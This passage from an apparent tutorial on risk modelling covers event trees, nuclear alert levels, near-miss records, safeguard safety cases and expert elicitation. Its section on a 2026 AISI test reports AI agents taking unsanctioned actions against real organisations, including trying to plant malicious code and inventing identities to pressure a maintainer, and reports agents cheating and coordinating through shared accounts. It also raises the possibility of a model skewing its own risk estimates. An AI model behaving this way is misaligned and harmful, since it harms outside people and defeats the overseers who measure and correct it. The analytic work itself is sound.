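Moving both countries' submarines cuts the median by two-thirds in the base case and by nine-tenths when only crises are dangerous. This follows from the tree. An unexplained first-stage alarm matters only in a crisis, so moving the submarines does not reduce the risk from the route through calm times. Lower alert reduces the probability of every route, roughly in proportion to the time spent on lower alert. That result is more robust than the estimate of 0.009, because a measure that halves the probability of every route halves the total whatever the other inputs are.

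It depends on countries staying on lower alert during crises too, when they would be likely to raise their alert level. Barrett and colleagues considered the limiting case in which both countries stay on lower alert nearly all the time when tensions are low. This removes only the route through calm times, which leaves the median of 0.003 in the last column.

Their test of alarm rates also shows the difference between observing a lower rate and causing one. They varied how common false alarms are now and have been since 1975, and found that lowering the rate reduced the risk less than proportionally. This was because they had estimated the chance of an alarm reaching the final conference partly from the number of past alarms that never got there, so fewer past alarms would give less evidence that the chance is low. A better sensor installed tomorrow would reduce future alarms without changing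 the historical record, so that particular offset shouldn't apply to it.

Both measures could also create risks that the tree doesn't include. Barrett and colleagues noted that a country might exploit the expectation that its submarines are far away to launch a surprise attack from close range. They also noted that a first strike could become more tempting if one side learned to detect the other's alert level before the other side could do the same. Their employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called for analysis of how the measures would affect other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before anyone recommends either one.

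The model also cannot include measures that make crises rarer, because Barrett and colleagues treated the probability of a crisis as an outside input. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), a later paper by Barrett for the research organisation RAND recommended that the United States consider visible adjustments to its forces that would reduce the threat to Russia's ability to strike back. If these worked, they might make crises less frequent and also make Russian leaders less inclined to believe an alarm, so they would need to be marked at two places in the tree.

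### Prevention, response and resilience

The nuclear model ends at a launch, but people can still affect how bad the outcome is after that. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the whole path to extinction into three stages with a layer of defence at each. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response makes a catastrophe less likely to become a severe global one. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe will lead to extinction. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

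p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, so a late transition deserves as much attention as an early one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times for a given amount of money. A probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. For instance, there is little hope of keeping the damage from a large asteroid impact local, so they would put resources into deflecting asteroids and securing food production, and very little into the stage between. The response layer can do more against an epidemic, which grows in many steps and gives people repeated chances to slow it, especially early on. A nuclear war can grow from a few people's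 decisions to a global scale in very few steps, which leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would achieve a great deal.

Late interventions can also reduce the risk from several routes at once, because different routes may share the same last step. An analysis of only one route can miss this advantage. In the classification by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, an asteroid strike and a nuclear war started by a false alarm both threaten extinction by making it impossible to grow enough food. A secure food supply would help with both, while deflecting asteroids or lowering alert levels would help with only one. At the facility, treatment for people exposed to a release would act on the last fork of all three routes. It could also help on a route that nobody had thought to draw, whereas a lock probably would not.

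The case for late interventions is weaker if extinction isn't the only end state that counts. Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1. The chance of a catastrophe is then 20%, of a global catastrophe 10%, and of extinction 1%. Halving e lowers the chance of extinction to 0.5% but doesn't change the other two. Halving c lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount, and also lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 10% and of a global catastrophe to 5%. Anyone who also cares about deaths in catastrophes that humanity survives therefore has a reason to prefer the earlier intervention at equal cost. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call avoiding catastrophe altogether the most desirable outcome.

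Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one of them soon run out. With a small budget, it may be best to spend everything on one layer. Their formula does not determine how much each layer should get, and it leaves out interactions between layers. Their example of an interaction is traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which are part of the response but might slow research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal. The restrictions would need a mark at two forks, because they would lower the probability at one and raise it at the other.

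## Estimating branch probabilities from records, trials and tests

After marking the fork where an intervention acts, the analyst needs probabilities for its branches. The simplest source is a count of how many cases reached the fork and how many got past it. Suppose the facility's log for the last ten years shows 20 break-in attempts by outsiders, two of whom reached the material. That matches the 0.1 for access on Route A, though strictly it is the probability that a thief gets in given that somebody logged the attempt. If another 20 thieves gave up at the fence unnoticed, the true figures are four attempts a year and a probability of 0.05. Multiplying attempts by probability gives 0.2 entries a year in both cases, so the error does no harm as long as both numbers come from the same log. The estimate of entries would be wrong if the analyst took the number of attempts from police intelligence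 and the probability from the log.

Trials and tests also come with conditions attached, and these usually differ from the conditions at the fork.

### Near misses

Catastrophes are too rare for counts to give a reliable probability, but their first few steps are more common. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended using the study's methods to analyse precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979.

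As NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, plant operators report certain events, a first screening removes about 85% of the reports, and analysts study the rest with a risk model of the plant concerned. They calculate one of two probabilities:

- If something started an accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power, they set the probability of that event to 1, include any equipment failures that came with it, and calculate the chance of damage to the reactor core.
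- If equipment was out of order but nothing started a sequence, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines a fault as a precursor if it added at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. The threshold for a significant precursor is one in a thousand for any event. The NRC list for 2024 includes an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant that was inoperable for 96 days. Suppose, with invented rates, that losing the generator raised the frequency of core damage from 0.00001 to 0.00003 a year. The fault then added 0.00002 × 96/365, or about five in a million, to the probability of core damage.

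The most serious events come much closer to an accident. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. The crew recovered, so a count of damaged cores would not include this event, but NRC analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at one in 100.

Only the first part of such a figure is observed, and the rest comes from the model's estimates of what could have happened next. At the facility, a thief who gets in but fails later is a near miss with a conditional probability of catastrophe of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005. Two such thieves in ten years give 0.01 expected catastrophes per decade, or 0.001 a year, which is the figure for Route A. The log is good evidence for the rate of 0.2 entries a year but isn't evidence for the 0.005.

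Near misses can also reveal a route that the model lacks, and the NRC uses the program to correct its plant models. But the record has gaps. Operators don't usually report the failure of one set of equipment when another set can do the same job, so analysts miss some cases in which two faults overlapped. A rise in reported near misses can therefore mean more danger or better reporting. Analysts also look back no more than a year for overlapping faults, and most of the plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant.

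### Few failures or none

Many steps have never been completed in any record, and zero out of n is a poor estimate of a probability. A better question is how large the probability could be without making the record surprising. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the rule of three. After no failures in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Twenty break-ins without a single entry would give a bound of 15% by the rule and 13.9% exactly. The earlier limit of 0.06 a year for unforeseen catastrophes was the same rule applied to 50 years. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 tries without a failure, which is why testing alone seldom establishes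 a very small branch probability.

The bound ignores anything the analyst knew beforehand. A beta-binomial update combines prior knowledge with the count. The analyst describes the prior belief about p by a beta distribution, a curve proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

which has a mean of a/(a + b). The probability of k successes in n tries is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the new curve is also a beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is

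(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore counts as a + b imaginary tries, a of them successful. Suppose the manager of a new facility borrows the 0.1 for access from similar sites and gives it the weight of ten tries. Then a is 1 and b is 9, and after 20 attempted break-ins with no entry, the estimate falls to 1/30, or 3.3%. If the manager had given the prior the weight of 100 tries, the estimate would fall only to 10/120, or 8.3%. With so few data, the estimate depends heavily on how much the manager trusts the comparison with other sites. People who disagree about that can express their disagreement as a number of tries.

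### Ten runs out of 122

Both formulas assume that the tries are independent and similar to the cases at the fork. Recent test results show how much an estimate can depend on these assumptions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set AI agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

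Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson interval gives a 95% range for a proportion p̂ observed in n tries:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here the interval runs from 4.5% to about 14%. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 3.3% to 13.1%, and it fails when the count is zero because its interval then has no width.

AISI tested seven models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

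| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The 8.2% therefore depends largely on how often AISI chose to run Mythos 5. An analyst who needs a branch probability for one model should start from that model's row, even though its interval is wider.

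The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs therefore gave only as much information as 40 independent ones (an arbitrary figure), the interval around 8.2% would widen to between 3% and 21%.

The conditions of the test matter even more. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Errors in some of the prompts led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain what internet use was allowed. The 8.2% is therefore the probability of unsanctioned action given a hard hacking task, open internet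 access, no classifiers and unclear instructions. A tree for ordinary commercial use needs the probability given ordinary tasks with classifiers on, and AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Treating 8.2% as an upper limit would also be risky, because an agent that works for weeks has more opportunities than an agent in a single test run.

The rate also depends on what counts as an event. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported separate AISI figures for cheating, defined as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, more than four times its rate in the table. Many forms of cheating don't involve the outside world, so the 12.6% figure measures a different event from a branch called "agent acts against a real organisation".

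There is even less evidence on the next fork, whether such an action causes harm. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the ten runs. Even if the runs were independent, ten without harm would leave an exact upper bound of 26% on the probability of harm from such an action.

The results also can't show how much an intervention would help. Clearer instructions might reduce the 8.2%, but finding out would require running the same challenge with and without them. A standard calculation shows that a test would need about 550 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 8% to 4%.

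### A trial with laboratory novices

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the probability of an outcome under an intervention, P(y | do(x)), because apart from the intervention, the groups differ only by chance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to measure uplift, the rise in a person's chance of success from using a tool such as an AI system. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and no human instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.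 The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but it could not rule out a more than twofold benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

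They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raises the success rate on a typical single task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, not the 2.9 an analyst would get by cubing 1.42. Multiplying a branch probability of 5% by 1.32 gives 6.6%, and the interval gives a range of 3.5% to 12%.

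Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. If the tree treats completing the whole sequence as a single branch, the estimate leaves out this evidence of partial progress. This is a practical reason to split a condition into steps when few people complete all of it.

The trial's success rates still can't be used directly as the probability of a branch in a weapons tree. They are too high for real attackers, who would have to equip and supply their own laboratory and carry out the tasks as one project. The trial's participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, and did each task separately. On the other hand, attackers who managed to equip a laboratory would probably be more capable than the average participant, since most participants were undergraduates. They could also study outside fixed hours, which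 the trial forbade. Newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial's ratio is its most useful result for a tree because the baseline rates depend so much on the set-up, but even the ratio may differ for more skilled people.

### What benchmark scores add

AI models in mid-2025 already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark score measures the probability that a model answers correctly given an expert-written question, whereas the branch probability is the chance that a person completes a physical task with the model's help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did not do better on the cell culture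 task, the only one with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that benchmark results, safeguard tests and incidents can all update a Bayesian network. How far a score should move an estimate depends on how much more likely that score would be if the model were dangerous. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that a model provides strong uplift. A model with strong uplift would almost certainly pass the benchmark, say with probability 0.95, but a model without it would also pass with probability 0.8. After a pass, the chance of strong uplift is

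0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 34%,

hardly more than before. After a fail it would be 10%. A benchmark that nearly every new model passes can therefore clear a weak model but says little about a strong one.

### From safeguard tests to prevented misuse

Tests of safeguards have a similar gap between what they measure and what the tree needs. A company that releases an AI model can pay people to try to get past its safeguards, but the hours they spend are not a probability of catastrophe. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to get from one to the other for attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000:

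1. Experts assemble a set of harmful requests representative of what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Testers, known as a red team, try to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled as the hours add up. If a tester would have lost an account, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one, which it estimates in a separate test.
3. The combined results give E(r), the total time spent evading safeguards in order to fulfil r requests.
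4. Experts use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate p_pre(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t with an unprotected model, and Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time. Without safeguards, r requests take a time of r/Q.
5. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r). The new success curve, p_post, is therefore the old one shifted to later times:

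p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

6. Attackers differ in how long they are willing to keep trying. If f(t) describes the spread of those times, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success, the expected damage a year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once with p_post and once with p_none, the curve for a world in which it has not released the model. The difference between the two results is the uplift that remains despite the safeguards.

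In this example with invented numbers, the safeguards double the time everything takes, so six months of effort achieves what three months would with an unprotected model.

| Time the attacker is willing to spend | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
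| 6 months | 20% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | – | 1.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The unprotected model adds 2.9 percentage points to attackers' average chance of success, and the protected one adds 0.5. The safeguards therefore prevent 83% of the uplift. They reduce the total risk by less, because attackers succeed 1.1% of the time even without the model.

The result depends on the shape of E(r) as well as its size. If one discovery, made after two weeks, let the attacker ask everything else freely, six months of effort would equal five and a half months with an unprotected model. Interpolating on the same success curve gives an average of about 3.0%, and the safeguards would prevent only about a third of the uplift. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. In one of their simulations, a universal method of evasion suddenly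 appeared, and the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit. A developer that could respond within one month would have had time to act, but Clymer and colleagues note that this would be too slow if attackers needed only a few days.

Only E(r) comes from the safeguard tests. Experts estimate the number of attempts, attackers' patience and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its six assumptions are false, though they think each can be made cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the toy model accounts for people who run out of patience but not for those who never start. Another is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. If evasion takes long enough, the shifted curve can fall below the curve for attackers who don't use the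 AI model. The formula then gives a negative uplift, although sensible attackers would stop trying to use the AI model before that point.

### How often checks fail

An institutional check can fail because nobody looks or because somebody looks and misses the problem. Records usually show only the problems that were caught, so inspection results, such as those the NRC publishes in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, cannot by themselves give a miss rate. If inspectors report 100 problems, there could have been 110 to find or 1,000.

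One remedy is to plant problems. Suppose the facility's manager secretly creates 30 discrepancies in the stock and the counters find 24. The miss rate is 20%, with a Wilson interval from about 10% to 37%. This rate applies to the kinds of discrepancy the manager thought of, and a thief who falsifies the paperwork may be harder to catch. A second remedy is to have two people inspect separately. If the first finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, including 12 of the first's 20, that suggests the second detects 60% of problems. The total would then be about 15/0.6 = 25, of which the two together found 23. If both overlook the same difficult cases, this method overestimates the detection rate and underestimates the total.

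Checks that depend on quick action are harder to measure. Analysts of human reliability usually start with an error rate for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure and training. The NRC's precursor analysts first calculate the risk as if the crew did nothing to recover failed equipment, then consider what the crew could have done. In 1996 the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power while one emergency generator was out for maintenance, and a breaker on the other failed to close. Operators closed the breaker after 2 hours and 25 minutes. This shows that such a recovery is possible, but it is only one data point on how often crews would manage it in time.

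The AISI incident offers some direct evidence about two checks. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, but AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI's monitoring, which it had not designed to watch the tests as they ran, raised an alert about one system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs for similar behaviour. A complete review like this can give the miss rate of a quicker check, if the review itself misses little.

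## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

Some forks, such as whether leaders would launch missiles after a serious false alarm in a crisis, have no usable records, trials or tests. Analysts usually fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Jackson and colleagues see it partly as a way to make up for weak tests, because experts have to infer a risk model's inputs from what the tests measure. They add that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to start from.

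### Wording the question

An expert who is asked about a branch has to be told everything that has already happened on the route. If the question is only "How likely is a thief to make the material usable?", the expert may picture any would-be thief. In the earlier example with skilled and unskilled outsiders, 10% of all attackers could make the material usable, compared with 20% of those who get past the locks. Using the 10% in the tree would halve the estimated risk from Route A.

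It is better to ask, "If 100 outsiders had each reached the material, with the present locks in place, how many would process enough of it for a catastrophic release within a month?" This wording states the earlier conditions, the outcome and the time limit. Decision analysts check such questions with a clarity test, which a question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

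The question should also specify whether to imagine learning that a condition holds or to imagine someone bringing it about. For example, "Suppose an AI model passes this benchmark next year" also suggests that AI is advancing quickly, in which case defenders might have better tools too. An analyst who wants only the effect of that one model has to add that everything else stays the same.

Murray and colleagues ask experts what value a number in the risk model would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI model available to the attackers could solve. The experts assume that the AI model succeeds at this task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve of branch probability against benchmark performance. The experts also have to infer what else such an AI model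 could do, and they can draw different conclusions from the same task.

Small ambiguities in a question can change the answers a lot. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models in place of experts and asked them about the size of ransom payments. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the average among victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, which is the average over all successful attacks. If the decision to pay has its own fork in the event tree, that mistake counts the 30% twice and reduces the expected ransom from $165,000 to $49,500. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, one model's answers came within 6% of the median from human experts.

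### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) explains how to run the IDEA procedure.

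1. Investigate. A facilitator explains the questions and hands out the evidence. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African plants and animals, this took a one-hour online meeting, and the organisers often regrouped the species after hearing the experts' comments. Each expert then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds.
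2. Discuss. The experts compare the group's answers and the reasons for them. They try to agree on what the question means, but not on the answer.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

Anonymous answers make it harder for a senior or talkative expert to sway the others. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* gives this reason for keeping scores anonymous in both rounds. Asking experts to think about the bounds before their best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

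Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale. If an expert gives bounds L and U, a best guess B and confidence C, the range at a standard confidence S runs from

B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert answers the question about the 100 thieves with a low of 10, a high of 35 and a best guess of 20, and is 70% confident in the range. To reach 90% confidence, the analyst stretches the range to 7 to 39. This stretching is only a convention, and for probabilities the analyst has to cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

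The discussion is most useful when it exposes a misreading of the question. Suppose four experts give best guesses of 10, 15, 20 and 75 percent, with a mean of 30 percent. During the discussion, the fourth expert realizes that they were counting material made usable in any form, and revises their guess to 25 percent. The mean falls to 17.5 percent because one expert corrected a misreading, not because of pressure to agree.

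The formula for combining experts' answers matters little when the answers are close, but it matters a lot when they span orders of magnitude. If three experts put a probability at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the mean is 3.4%, the median is 0.1% and the geometric mean is 0.22%. The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, which may be appropriate if that expert knows something the others don't. The analyst should choose the formula before seeing the answers.

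Averaging each branch separately can also misstate the experts' average overall probability when some experts consistently give higher numbers than others. If one expert gives 0.1 for each of two steps and another gives 0.5 for each, their products are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Averaging each step first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the numbers for one run of their model from a single expert.

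Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They put 76 participants into eight groups and scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known. A group's pooled judgement was almost always more accurate than its members' individual judgements, and discussion improved the answers further. Events that happen within months are much easier to check than a branch of an event tree that leads to catastrophe, so the study is better evidence for the procedure than for any particular number it produces.

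Asking experts is also slow. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for one risk model, even after leaving out the effect of AI on steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time. They brought in superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to question the experts' reasoning. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought such forecasters could sometimes compete with specialists, but doubted they could do so on highly technical questions about AI.

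Murray and colleagues also tested one expert who reviewed their baseline figures. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch a badly wrong number, but a test of one reviewer provides little evidence about smaller errors.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Equal weighting gives a poor judge as much say as a good one. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, bases the weights on a test:

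1. Experts answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below.
2. These three values make four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them.
3. The analyst compares the actual shares sᵢ with the expected shares pᵢ by computing I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, this is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI.
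4. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually sets the cutoff to give the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

The calibration score falls steeply when too few answers land inside an expert's 90% ranges. With 20 questions, and an expert's hits and misses each split evenly between high and low, the score is 1 if 18 answers are in range, 0.62 if 16 are, and 0.006 if 12 are. Suppose one expert has 16 answers in range and an information score of 1, and another has 12 in range and an information score of 2 because their ranges are narrower. The first would get about 98% of the weight. If the first gives a branch a probability of 10% and the second gives it 40%, the weighted estimate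 is just under 11%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the classical model. On the original questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. When Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted forecasts about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions, though also less well calibrated.

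An analyst who mainly fears overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights. Colson and Cooke's result also depends on having calibration questions that resemble the ones the experts are being asked to answer. There are plenty of these for offshore drilling but none for a launch decision in a nuclear crisis, where an expert who knows last year's alarm rates may still misjudge how a president would react. Hemming has worked out how to add Cooke's weights to IDEA, so an analyst can combine the same answers with equal weights and with Cooke's, and see whether the choice matters.

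### Language models as estimators

Experts who understand both AI and the relevant danger are scarce, and a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz therefore replaced the human panel with language models. They gave one model five expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate with reasons, another instance of the model summarised the answers without names, and the simulated experts then revised their estimates.

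Lorenz and Fritz first tried this on questions with known answers, using a single round. The panel saw how other AI agents had scored on a cyber security benchmark and had to predict the score of one more agent, which had been held back. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations dropped to 0.30 or below, so the good results depended on knowing which systems the scores belonged to.

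For questions with no known answer, the researchers compared the models with human panels. Two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on how much an AI model would help someone develop malware, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one group. Agreement with people is a weak test when the people disagree this much. The models also diverged from human experts on long-range questions and on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers.

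Language models give much less reliable ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. On one set of American health questions, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. Newer models may do better, but an analyst would have to check whether they do.

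Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, divided each error by the width of the model's range, and found a multiple q of the width that would have covered about 95% of the errors. New ranges extend q widths either side of the best guess. If q is 1.5, a guess of 10% with a range from 5% to 15% gets a new range from 0% to 25%, cut off at 0% because a probability can't be negative. This works when the new questions resemble the old ones, so it faces the same shortage of comparable questions as Cooke's weights.

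A panel of five roles on one model also provides less variety than it appears to. Lorenz and Fritz found that, in the first round on a set of ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Close agreement within one model's panel is therefore poor evidence of certainty, and the difference between models is a better guide to how uncertain the estimate is.

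Jackson and colleagues make the more basic objection that using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular. If language models in general misjudge their own abilities, the same error will enter every branch that concerns uplift. A more capable model might also recognise what the estimates are for and deliberately skew its answers. Benchmark tests like those of Lorenz and Fritz don't settle this, because a model could predict published scores well and still be wrong, or misleading, about an attack that nobody has attempted. The objection is weaker for branches that don't concern uplift, such as whether a patrol notices a thief. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out these estimates, since there are so few human experts, but they call for outside checks and human oversight. They also expect policymakers to trust a human panel more, even if a model is equally accurate.

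### What happens when people split a judgement

The choice of branches in a tree influences the answers people give. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. They showed other people the same tree with three branches removed. This second group should have added the share belonging to the removed branches to "all other problems".

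| Cause | Full tree | Tree with three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Based on the first group's figures, the last entry in the shorter tree should have been 47%, but people put it at 14% and spread most of the difference over the causes shown. Experienced mechanics did somewhat better, estimating 22% when the figure should have been 44%. An expert who looks at a neat diagram and says "other routes" add little may be making the same mistake.

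Listing possibilities separately has the opposite effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. For unnatural causes, the average answer to the single question was 32% and the separate answers added up to 53%, which was further from the true figure of about 8%. An analyst who splits "access gained" into five ways of getting in and adds the answers will probably get a larger number than one who asks about access as a whole, but the larger number isn't necessarily more accurate.

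Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by dividing probability evenly among the options they are given and then adjust too little. They called the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. The bias was smaller for people who knew the subject, but Fox and Clemen found it even among leading experts in decision analysis.

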